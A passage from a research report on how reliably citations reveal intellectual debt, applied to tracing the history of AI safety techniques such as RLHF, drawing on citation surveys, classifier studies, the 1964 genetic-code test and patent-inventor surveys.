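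Harriet Zuckerman's test is less convincing. She argued that authors who cite to persuade would concentrate on well-known papers, but reported that only 6.3% of 10.6 million citations went to documents cited at least ten times in five years. Her source, Garfield's table, was organised by cited document, so the 6.3% may be a share of documents instead of citations. In that case, if the other documents averaged two citations each, the 6.3% would have received at least a quarter of all citations.

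The two accounts also overlap more than their dispute suggests. In 1985, Terrence Brooks asked 26 researchers why they had included each of 900 references in their recent articles. Persuasion was the most common motive and giving credit the least important, but about 70% of the references had more than one motive. White pointed out that the respondents probably took "persuasion" to mean building a case. Authors can build a case with work they really used. In 2017, "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" said that its algorithm followed the same basic approach as Akrour's, which acknowledged a predecessor and also showed reviewers that the approach had a history.

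Henry Small suggested in 1978 that a much-cited work can become shorthand for a concept. An author who mentions adversarial examples and cites Szegedy's 2014 paper may only be telling readers what the term means. Such a citation needn't acknowledge a debt or flatter anyone, and the most famous papers probably receive many of them.

### Politeness and copying

Some authors admit to citing for social reasons. In *A Probe into Causes of Non-citation Based on Survey Data* (2015), 51 participants (25.76%) said they would cite authors to maintain good relationships in their field, and 64 (32.32%) thought it important to please a journal's editors by citing its papers. Nineteen would cite someone because that person reviewed for a journal in which they wanted to publish.

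These are percentages of people, so they don't measure what share of references are courtesies. Someone who adds one friendly citation to a list of fifty counts the same as someone who adds twenty. People may also be reluctant to admit the habit in a survey.

Repeated mistakes suggest that authors also copy references from one another. Nicolaisen describes a study by Broadus of a 1975 textbook that got one word wrong in the title of an article it cited. Of 148 later papers that cited both the book and the article, 23% repeated the mistake. Simkin and Roychowdhury later found that nearly 80% of misprints were repetitions. These figures show that a citation can spread through other papers' reference lists, but they don't show what share of cited works authors never read, because an author may read an article and still copy the reference for convenience.

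### How many references matter?

In 1975, Moravcsik and Murugesan published the best-known early count. They classified 706 references in 30 articles on theoretical high-energy physics, published in *Physical Review* between 1968 and 1972, and judged 41% to be perfunctory, meaning the article didn't really need them. Another 14% were negative. Chubin and Moitra applied their own categories to 43 physics articles from 1968 and 1969 and found only 20% of the references nonessential and 5% negative. Engineers who answered Cano's questionnaire, which was based on Moravcsik and Murugesan's categories, called 26% of the references in their own articles nonessential.

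Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) surveyed authors on a much larger scale in *Status drives how we cite*. They emailed 63,049 corresponding authors with papers published in 2015 and asked each about two references. The 9,380 who took part rated how much 17,154 references had influenced their research choices, from 1 (the paper would have been very similar without the reference) to 5 (the reference had motivated the entire project). A score of 4 meant the reference had affected a core part of the paper, such as the choice of theory or method.

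The authors, who ought to know, gave 54% of the references a score of 1 or 2, meaning that these references had changed little or nothing in their research. The figure was almost the same, 53.6%, without self-citations and the responses from a side experiment.

The sample may make influence look rarer than it is. To choose the first reference for each author, Teplitskiy and colleagues took equal numbers of papers from every level of citation count, whereas real reference lists contain more highly cited papers, which tend to have more influence. The second reference was usually more highly cited, which partly corrects for this. The first was always at least five years old, so the survey is less informative about the recent sources that matter most in AI safety. Computer science was not one of its 15 main fields, though electrical engineering and telecommunications were included. Only about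 15% of the people contacted reached the last page.

In *Identifying Meaningful Citations*, Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni (2015) studied language processing, a field much closer to AI safety. They had an expert label 465 citations from a collection of 20,527 papers. A citation was important if the later paper used or extended the earlier work, and incidental if it only discussed that work or compared its own work with it. The expert labeled 14.6% of the citations important.

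A second expert checked some of the labels and agreed with 93.9% of them. Much of that agreement could arise by chance, because two people who each labelled 14.6% of citations important at random would agree about 75% of the time. The actual figure is well above that, so readers can apply the distinction fairly consistently. Lemire (2017), a co-author of an early paper on identifying influential references, quotes a review by Pride and Knoth in which three sets of human judgements put the influential share at 10.3%, 14.3% and 17.9%.

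### Why the shares differ

The studies used different tests for a weak reference:

| Study | Who judged | What counted as weak | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chubin and Moitra | Readers | Nonessential | 20% |
| Cano | Citing authors | Nonessential | 26% |
| Moravcsik and Murugesan | Readers | Perfunctory | 41% |
| Teplitskiy and colleagues | Citing authors | Minor or very minor influence | 54% |
| Valenzuela and colleagues | An expert reader | Neither used nor extended | 85% |

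A reference can be essential to an article without being a source of its method. An article about a new way to train robots may need to mention a rival method because readers would want to know how the two compare. Moravcsik and Murugesan could count that reference as necessary, while Valenzuela's team would call it incidental.

The two most recent studies in the table agree more closely than they appear to from their figures of 54% and 85%. Valenzuela's definition of importance resembles a score of 4 or 5 in the author survey, which meant the reference affected at least a core part of the paper. Teplitskiy and colleagues estimated that a reference had a 6.2% chance of scoring that high if it had been cited once, 15.6% if it had been cited 1,000 times, and 20.6% if it had been cited 10,000 times. The human judgements that Lemire quotes fall inside this range. So perhaps one reference in seven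 reflects a major debt, and a larger group had some moderate effect.

The answer also depends on who judges. A reader sees only the finished text and may miss that a reference in the introduction inspired the project. The author may remember, but may also have forgotten or prefer not to say. Nicolaisen objects that people are often partly unaware of why they found a work relevant, so even a sincere answer may be wrong. Neither reader nor author can find uncited influences by judging the reference list. The MacRobertses estimated that 15 papers on the history of genetics needed about 719 references to cover their influences but had only 216.

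### Does it average out?

Many citation analysts accept that individual reference lists are unreliable but argue that the errors average out over a large sample. This would be true if courtesy citations made up the same share of every paper's citations. If that share were 85%, for example, a paper with twice as many citations as another would still have about twice as much influence.

The author survey suggests that courtesy citations are spread unevenly. Highly cited papers received more of them in total, but a larger share of these papers' citations reflected major influence, which Gilbert's account wouldn't predict. At the estimated rates, 1,000 citations to one famous paper would include about 156 from authors it had greatly influenced. A thousand citations spread over 1,000 papers with one each would include about 62. Citation counts would then rank the famous paper correctly but understate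 its lead in influence.

One reason is that authors tended to discover highly cited papers earlier in a project, often through colleagues or talks, when the research could still change. They found more of the lightly cited ones later, through database searches. Teplitskiy and colleagues also showed some respondents the citation counts of the works they were rating. Seeing the counts lowered ratings for papers in the bottom half by citations and had no substantial effect on ratings for the top half. Fame may therefore lead people to read a paper more carefully and learn more from it. Their work then does depend on that paper, even if an equally good but obscure one could have supplied the same idea.

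These averages are a poor guide to any single link, because a lightly cited paper can still be the main source of a technique.

### Sorting citations with software

Reading every citing sentence is practical for one technique but not for a whole field, so researchers have trained software to do it. Valenzuela and colleagues gave their program 12 kinds of evidence about each citation, including how often the later paper mentions the earlier one, which sections the mentions appear in, whether the papers share authors, and whether the later paper uses phrases such as "we follow" or "we used". A mention in the methods section is a better sign of use than one under related work. The program learned from the labelled examples how much weight to give each kind of evidence.

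To compare the kinds of evidence, the team had the program use one at a time and required it to find 90% of the important citations. Precision is the share of citations it marked as important that really were:

| Evidence | Precision |
|---|---|
| Mentions, counted by section | 37% |
| Total mentions | 30% |
| Shared authors | 22% |
| Phrases such as "we follow" | 22% |
| Similar abstracts | 14% |
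| All 12 kinds | 62% |

Marking citations by how similar the two papers' abstracts were was no better than marking them at random, which would give a precision of about 14.6%. In this sample, a paper could cite another on a very similar subject without using its work, so maps based on wording may mislead.

Valenzuela and colleagues give the full program's precision as about 65%. If the sample had 68 important citations, the program would find about 61 of them and wrongly mark another 33 as important. A historian would then have 94 citations to check instead of 465. Without that check, about a third of the citations counted as important would be wrongly labeled.

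Language models can do a similar job when given a description of the categories and a few examples. In *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* (2025), Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues tested 12 models small enough to run on a desktop computer. They showed each model a citing sentence and asked it to choose the citation's purpose from a list. The list had three purposes for one dataset (background, method and comparison of results) and six for the other, including motivation, use and extension.

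They scored the models with F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of true cases that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Qwen 2.5 14B achieved the best F1 scores, about 78% with three categories and about 65% with six. Further training improves such models, and larger or newer ones may well do better. But the experts in Valenzuela's study agreed on only 83.6% of citations when choosing among four categories, so a model that scored much higher would partly be learning one expert's habits.

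The choice of categories matters as much as the score. The three-category dataset has no category for motivation, so a paper cited as the reason for a whole project would probably count as background. The six-category version is much more useful for tracing a safety agenda, though the models are less accurate with it.

Even a perfect classifier could only classify what authors chose to write. A program that read only the citing sentence would probably label Stiennon's reference to the 2017 preferences paper as background, although Valenzuela's program would detect that the two papers shared authors. More accurate software couldn't determine whether the 2017 team built on Akrour's papers or found them afterwards, because the citing sentence doesn't contain that information.

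### What a citation of "Concrete Problems" can mean

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is a hard case for all these schemes because it set out problems for other people to work on. A later paper might cite it for its motive, for a definition or for a method. The citing sentences in this table are invented:

| Purpose | Citing sentence | Label under Valenzuela's scheme | Likely score in Teplitskiy's survey |
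|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | "AI systems may cause harm that their designers did not intend (Amodei et al., 2016)." | Incidental | Anything from 1 to 5 |
| Definition | "We use 'reward hacking' in the sense of Amodei et al. (2016)." | Unclear | 1 or 2 |
| Method used | "We run an experiment that Amodei et al. (2016) proposed." | Important | 4 or 5 |

The first sentence could come from an engineer who read "Concrete Problems" as a student and changed careers because of it, or equally from someone who needed a reference for the opening paragraph and copied one from another paper. The engineer would give the citation a 5, the highest score in the author survey, while Valenzuela's scheme would class both citations as incidental. The sentence is therefore almost useless as evidence of the kind of influence a research agenda is most likely to have.

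The definition is an example of Small's shorthand. Software that looks for phrases such as "we use" might also misclassify it, although the author has borrowed only a term. Adopting a term can still matter if it leads people to see several failures as one problem, but that would be hard to establish from a single paper.

Three real works show how varied the uses are. They are a convenience sample and purely illustrative:

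- **Christiano's 2017 team** cited "Concrete Problems" for concerns about misaligned AI, which is a motive. Dario Amodei co-wrote both papers, so the concern was probably sincere, but the team didn't need the earlier paper to learn of it.
- **Roytburg and Miller** cited it in their account of how the field began, which is a claim about history and fits none of the three categories.
- **Toner and Acharya** discussed it as an object of study, because of its odd place on CSET's map.

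None of the three used a method from the paper. That is no evidence of how often other people did, especially since two of the three are studies of the research field and did not need a training method or an experiment.

A reasonable start would be for two readers to sort every citing sentence in a random sample of twenty technical papers and count each paper under its strongest use. This would give only a rough answer. If three of the twenty had used a method, the best estimate would be 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 36%. That could show that method use was uncommon, but testing whether university researchers used the paper more than company researchers did would take several hundred papers unless the difference was very large.

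To find out why a paper was cited, the readers would have to ask the citing authors, preferably with a question whose answer can be checked. If asked "Were you influenced by this paper?", authors might say yes out of politeness. It would be better to ask when they read it and what they were working on at the time, because old drafts or grant applications could confirm the dates.

### Reference lists drafted by language models

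Merton's and Gilbert's theories both assume that authors choose their own references. That assumption is no longer safe, because researchers now use language models to help write papers, and a model may suggest a work that the author has never read and has no particular wish to cite as a courtesy.

*Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises experiments by Algaba and colleagues in which reference lists generated by models were strongly skewed towards highly cited and more recent works, prestigious venues and shorter titles. If authors accept such suggestions, famous papers will gain citations without gaining influence, and older sources will drop out of reference lists even faster than they already do.

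Part of the preference could come from memorization, since famous papers appear more often in a model's training data. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) removed the need for recall by giving models 30 papers to choose from in each prompt, drawn at random from a set of 120 real papers. Every model still cited some papers far more, and others far less, than chance would explain. Domain experts who completed 53 of the same prompts showed no comparable effect.

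The experiment then ran in rounds, with papers written by the models joining the set. The real papers' share of citations eventually fell to 15.6%, but they had also become rare in the panels, and models cited the surviving ones on a rising share of their appearances. The models' narrow choice of citations in a single round is more relevant to citation tracing, because if many authors consult the same few models, their reference lists may agree for reasons unrelated to what any of them used.

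Language models also invent references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines data from GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI-written text. GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and flagged 100 references in 53 of them as probably invented. Each paper had passed three to five reviewers. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one such reference at three language processing conference series in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers appeared at the most recent conference in the sample.

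Invented references are still rare but are becoming more common. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) reports a sharp rise in four collections of papers, steepest from 2024. Fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing tended to have more invented references, although the correlation was moderate (r = 0.441). In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers. One conference had 3 in its 2025 proceedings and 17 in 2026. These counts include only references that someone could show to be false, so the true numbers are probably higher.

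For tracing a technique, an invented reference does less harm than a real one that nobody needed, because a database can't match a work that doesn't exist and so usually adds no link. If the NeurIPS papers averaged 40 references each (an assumed figure), the 100 invented ones would be about one in 1,900. Partly false references cause more trouble. *Testing Our Foundations* describes one with the title and venue of a real paper but entirely wrong authors, all of them prominent in the field. Matching it by title would add a link to the real paper, and matching it by name would credit people who had nothing to do with that paper.

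When a language model adds a real but unnecessary reference to a paper, the reference passes every check because the work exists, its details are correct and it probably suits the sentence. A classifier may even correctly label it as background, but the link it adds to the citation graph reflects the model's choice. Invented references may help to estimate how often this happens, because a model probably drafted the reference list of a paper that contains one. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* found that biases in the invented references largely extended to the valid references beside them.

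The main trail behind learning from human feedback isn't affected, because its four papers date from 2017 to 2022, before the sharp rise. Papers on the safeguards in current models are recent enough to be affected. The author survey drew on papers from 2015, so its finding that highly cited works have more influence per citation may not hold for reference lists that a model helped to write. Repeating the survey would help, but authors would now need to remember which references they had chosen themselves.

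## How well has citation tracing matched histories known by other means?

One way to check citation tracing is to try it on a history already worked out from other evidence. Garfield, Sher and Torpie (1964), in *The Use of Citation Data in Writing the History of Science*, did this for the genetic code, the system by which DNA determines which proteins a cell makes. Eugene Garfield's company had just produced its first large citation indexes, and the team wanted to know whether historians could use them.

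For comparison, they used Isaac Asimov's popular book *The Genetic Code* (1963). They picked out 40 discoveries, from the isolation of the first amino acids in 1820 to the decoding of the first piece of the code in 1961, and found 65 papers that reported them. They also took from the book 43 connections in which one discovery depended on an earlier one. Asimov stated 29 of these outright, and the team inferred the other 14 from his account. They then searched the papers' references for links between the same discoveries.

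Asimov wrote his book essentially from memory, without using the original papers or their reference lists. This makes it a better check than a history based on references, because any agreement with the citations couldn't come from copying them.

The references confirmed 28 of Asimov's 43 connections, or 65%. They also showed 31 links he hadn't mentioned, but none between 11 of the discoveries and anything earlier on the list. Garfield and colleagues concluded that citation analysis was a valid way to write accurate histories of science, though they didn't think it could replace the historian.

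### What counted as a link

The 65% agreement depends on a generous definition of a link. Only 15 of Asimov's 43 connections (35%) appeared as a direct reference from one milestone paper to another. The rest of the agreement came from indirect links, which the team divided into strong and weak.

The team counted an indirect link as strong if it ran through another paper by one of the milestone authors. For example, James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 papers on the structure of DNA cited a later paper by Linus Pauling and Robert Corey, but not the pair's milestone papers on the helical structure of proteins.

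A link was weak if it ran through other people's papers or relied on a mention in the text or a personal communication. The link from Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase's 1952 virus experiment to Oswald Avery's discovery that DNA carries genetic information went through a 1949 review and then a 1947 paper by Hermann Muller. Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei's link to Severo Ochoa was a personal communication, which an ordinary citation database wouldn't contain.

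| Type of link | In Asimov's account | Not in his account | Share in his account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 15 | 10 | 60% |
| Strong indirect | 7 | 16 | 30% |
| Weak indirect | 6 | 5 | 55% |
| All | 28 | 31 | 47% |

(The percentages are original calculations from the team's counts.) Weak links did surprisingly well, but there were only 11 of them. The search was also uneven, because the team followed chains through outsiders' papers only when a discovery had no other link to earlier work.

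Garfield and colleagues expected that a larger index would reveal intermediate papers linking most of the unconnected discoveries. That would raise the 65% figure, but it would also connect discoveries that had little to do with each other, so a very loose search could match every connection Asimov described and still be useless.

The team made the test harder than necessary by using only the papers that best matched each discovery, since Watson and Crick's had very short reference lists. In 1954 Watson and Alexander Rich published a brief paper on the same subject that directly cited Avery, Hershey and Chase, and Erwin Chargaff, whose chemical measurements had helped establish DNA's structure. The team left it out because they didn't want to improve the result with "convenient" papers. Someone tracing a safeguard has the same choice between a company's announcement and the fuller paper that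 may follow it.

### What finding a link is worth

To judge how much to believe a particular citation, we need to know both the agreement rate and how often citations linked discoveries that Asimov didn't connect. The calculations that follow are original to this report, not taken from the 1964 study.

Forty discoveries make 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs. The study's appendix describes 60 links, but two of these are Ochoa and Arthur Kornberg citing each other, so there are 59 linked pairs:

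| | Linked by citation | Not linked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov reported dependence | 28 | 15 | 43 |
| Asimov didn't | 31 | 706 | 737 |
| Total | 59 | 721 | 780 |

Asimov connected 28 of the 59 linked pairs (47%) but only 43 of all 780 pairs (5.5%), so a link made dependence much more likely. A link was present in 65% of the pairs he connected (28 of 43) and 4.2% of the pairs he didn't (31 of 737), making it about 15 times more likely where he saw dependence.

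A missing link was much less informative. Links were missing from 35% of the pairs Asimov connected and 96% of the others, so a missing link reduced the odds of dependence to about 36% of their previous value (0.35 / 0.96).

Suppose a historian thinks there is an even chance that a safeguard drew on a certain paper. If these figures applied, finding a citation would raise the probability to about 94%, while finding none would lower it to about 27%, too high to rule the paper out.

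The factor of 15 is probably too high. Most of the 737 pairs were never likely to be linked, such as the isolation of amino acids in 1820 and a 1961 experiment on how quickly cells assemble haemoglobin. Someone tracing a safeguard considers only papers that could plausibly be its source. If just 200 of the 737 pairs were plausible (an invented figure) and they included all 31 of the extra links, a citation would be about four times as likely with dependence as without it. Finding a citation would then raise an even chance of dependence to 81% instead of 94%. The factor for a missing link would change little, from 0.36 to 0.41.

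The sample is also small. With 43 connections, sampling error alone leaves the confirmation rate anywhere between about 50% and 78%.

### Discoveries that seemed to come from nowhere

Garfield and colleagues described all 11 discoveries without earlier links as highly original, and thought they might be the ones that had brought fundamentally new information into the field. Asimov also treated seven of them as starting points, but he connected the other four to earlier discoveries on the list.

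Five of the 11 date from 1900 or earlier, when scientists cited earlier work less consistently. Hugo de Vries's paper on natural mutation had no references. The team recommended their method mainly for work published after about 1925, when references had become a standard part of a scientific paper. In their use of references, system cards are closer to de Vries's paper than to a journal article from the 1950s.

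Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance show the opposite problem. The only link to Mendel from a later milestone ran through a 1931 genetics textbook. He received three citations in the entire 1961 index, while the average cited author received 5.5. By then, geneticists presumably no longer thought the laws needed a reference.

### Where Asimov could be wrong

Asimov's popular book, written from memory, is an imperfect record of the genetic code's history, and Garfield and colleagues used citations to find at least one gap in it. They looked for authors whom Asimov hadn't named but whom the milestone papers cited repeatedly, and closely examined four papers by those authors. One, by Rich and David Davies in 1956, showed that RNA could form a two-stranded structure like DNA's. The team judged that it belonged on the list of milestones.

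Some of the 31 extra links are probably real dependencies too. The team thought they ranged from perfunctory acknowledgements to strong dependence on earlier work that Asimov hadn't described. If 15 of them (again an invented figure) were real, 43 of the 59 linked pairs would reflect real dependence, or 73% instead of 47%.

Other errors make the method look better than it is. The team testing citation analysis also decided which connections Asimov had implied, and those made up a third of the total. Asimov and the reference lists could also omit the same influence, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the omission. Rosalind Franklin isn't among the 89 people who wrote the milestone papers, although her unpublished X-ray results helped Watson and Crick find the structure of DNA.

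The team also had a large head start because it began with a list of discoveries. A person tracing a safeguard has to find the events as well as the links between them. Garfield (1971) acknowledged how hard this can be. The paper often cited as the classic report of insulin's clinical use doesn't contain the word "insulin", and Garfield thought that only judgement after the fact could identify a key paper.

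I am wary of applying any of these figures to AI safety. Molecular biologists published their main results in journals, and the 1964 team credited peer review with keeping the reference lists fairly complete. AI safety relies more on forum posts and conversation, and the MacRoberts study found that most influence went uncited even in biogeography.

Suppose only 30% of real dependencies in AI safety left a citation link, and false links were as rare as in 1964. Finding a link would still be useful, because a link would be about seven times as likely where there was dependence as where there was none. But a missing link would be very weak evidence against dependence, lowering its probability only from 50% to 42%.

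Main path analysis of the RLHF trail recovered the order in which the OpenAI teams said they had followed one another. This doesn't provide a second test, because the teams' statements came from the same papers as the citations, whereas Asimov's account came from a separate source.

### Asking the people who made the inventions

A more direct check is to ask people whether they knew the work they cited. In *The Meaning of Patent Citations*, Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Fogarty (2000) asked American inventors with patents granted in 1993 about three earlier patents each. The questionnaire described all three as cited, but the inventor's patent cited only two. The third, which the researchers called a placebo, was of the same age and technical class as one of the cited patents.

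The placebo solves the problem of the implausible pairs in the 1964 comparison. It also helps correct for inventors who claim to know a patent because they think they should.

The inventors gave the lowest possible score for familiarity in more than 80% of responses about placebos, compared with just under half of those about cited patents. On a combined scale from 2 to 10 for how closely the inventions were related, 50% of cited patents scored at least 5, but only 10% of placebos did. So citations carried information even when cited patents were compared with very similar ones.

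They also contained a lot of noise. The inventors reported learning about the cited invention at these stages:

| When the inventor learned of it | Share of citations |
|---|---|
| Before or during work on their own invention | About 38% |
| After essentially finishing | About a third |
| Not before the survey arrived | A little under a third |

Only citations in the first row could easily reflect a debt. Many inventors in the second group probably learned about the earlier patent while applying for their own. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that about half of all citations involved no communication that the inventors could perceive, and perhaps no visible technical relationship.

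The researchers also surveyed the inventors of some of the cited patents, expecting them to overstate their influence just as the citing inventors understated it. The cited inventors did see closer relationships, giving low scores for similarity of both technology and purpose in 25% of cases, compared with 44% for the citing inventors. In the 56 pairs where both sides answered, their scores for similarity of purpose had a correlation of only 0.14. A safeguard's developer and a cited paper's author could easily give different accounts of where the safeguard came from.

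These percentages may not apply to research papers. Patent attorneys and examiners can add citations that the inventor has never seen, whereas researchers normally choose or at least approve their own references. The survey also left out citations between patents with the same inventor or owner, which would probably have shown far more communication. References of that kind were the most trustworthy in the RLHF trail. Finally, the researchers received 166 responses from citing inventors and 214 from cited ones, about 37% of the people their questionnaires probably reached.

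The design would apply to AI safety better than the percentages do. An interviewer could show a developer two papers from a safeguard's reference list and one similar paper that isn't on it, then ask when the developer first heard of each.

### Two expert histories with opposite verdicts

Experts can also trace a technology's history without citations, by interviewing people and searching old files. Two large American studies from the 1960s did this and reached conflicting conclusions about the value of basic science.

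The US Defense Department ran Project Hindsight to find out whether its research had been worthwhile. Its teams examined 20 weapon systems and other major pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris missile and a navigation satellite. According to the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project Hindsight* (1969), they identified 710 "events", each a new idea and the work that first tested it. In about 61% of the events, the objective was to meet a specific weapon requirement. Only a few events came from basic science done for its own sake.

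The second study, TRACES (1968), was for the National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research. It followed mostly civilian technologies, such as the contraceptive pill and the video recorder, over a much longer period. It concluded that basic science had contributed a great deal.

The time window explains part of the disagreement. Project Hindsight counted only work done after the Second World War, and its teams finished collecting data by 1967. They found that basic research aimed at a specific problem took about nine years to reach a weapon system, while some basic research without such an aim took 20 years or more. A window of about two decades would therefore include most of the targeted research but miss much of the rest.

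Project Hindsight's choice of comparison further limited how far back it looked. Its teams looked only for science and technology that an older system with a similar purpose hadn't used. Sherwin and Isenson say in their *Science* article, *Project Hindsight*, that the older systems had been in use 10 to 20 years earlier, and that only 10% of the innovations behind the improvements existed when those systems were designed. But the comparison would have excluded any science that both generations of weapons relied on, however essential it was.

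Critics also objected that the study gave every event the same weight, a defect that citation graphs share. The invention of the transistor, one of the few events the study credited to basic science, counted as 1 of 710, the same as a minor improvement to a component.

The Defense Department was fairly open about these limits. Each team had about three months, and the 1969 report says the study "did not examine the role of basic science". It also says that basic researchers clearly contributed by educating future inventors. Given these limits, the study is poor evidence that basic science was unimportant, but its results are still evidence about where the recent improvements came from.

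The sponsors of both studies also had an interest in the result. Project Hindsight's field teams came from the armed services, and they traced 95% of the knowledge used in the weapons to research that the Defense Department had supported directly or indirectly, compared with the roughly 60% expected from spending alone. The department may have been good at funding what it needed, but its own staff decided what counted as an event.

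The dispute over RLHF arises in the same way. People can agree on every link and still give different answers because they start from different years. Most of the credit goes to researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind if the history starts in 2017, but earlier academics also get credit if it goes back to 2000 or 1952. A history of what makes this year's safeguards better than last year's would leave out nearly all of these people.

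### AI safety has no Asimov

Repeating the 1964 test on AI safety would require an account of which techniques depended on which earlier work, compiled without using reference lists. No such account seems to be generally accepted.

*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* comes closest on the academic side, but it is a list of contributions, not a history like Asimov's. Besides the work already mentioned, it includes AIXI (a theoretical model of an ideal learning agent), Gödel machines (programs that rewrite themselves once they can prove that a change is an improvement) and imitation learning. Only the entry on adversarial training names a later safety project that used the contribution, namely debate, in which AI systems argue and a person judges. One such link among 40 contributions wouldn't be enough to calculate a confirmation rate.

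The estimate of academia's total contribution can't serve as a benchmark either. To get the share of academic AI work relevant to controlling very advanced AI, the post's author used the formula:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of work that makes AI more capable, and CS is the fraction of that work that also helps with short-term safety. S is the share of work aimed at short-term safety, and SL is the fraction of short-term safety work that also helps in the long term. Both terms contain SL, so doubling it doubles the answer, and SL is also the number the two sides disagree about most.

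Buck thought his 70% figure for the dedicated groups implied a much larger discount on academic work than the author's 80%. If an 80% discount made the two sides' contributions equal, a discount of about 91% would give the dedicated groups 70% (this report's calculation). Another commenter, Vojta, thought not knowing about the risks of advanced AI might reduce the usefulness of a researcher's work by 10%, but wouldn't have been very surprised by 98%.

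The commenters disagreed about which fields belonged in the history. One argued that formal methods, which try to prove that a program meets a specification, weren't yet useful for AI safety because nobody could write a specification for something like "doesn't manipulate us". Another replied that several universities were trying to combine the two, and that Paul Christiano had suggested formal methods would help avoid catastrophes. A third complained that the post had missed commercial work. This commenter was installing AI models in hospital radiology clinics and had to build extra models to detect unusual images. Detecting such images is a safety problem by most definitions.

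The post's author asked Buck whether any reviews of alignment contributions existed. The author said that a collection of the field's main insights would be amazing, but that there hadn't been time to make one.

People who worked on a safeguard could still write a history to test citation tracing against, while they remember how they developed it. They would need to list what the safeguard depended on before looking at any reference lists, and people from rival teams and from the older academic field should separately do the same. They would also have to agree in advance how far back to go. They would need roughly 90 dependencies, about twice as many as Asimov's book supplied, to estimate within about 10 percentage points what share of dependencies leave a citation link.
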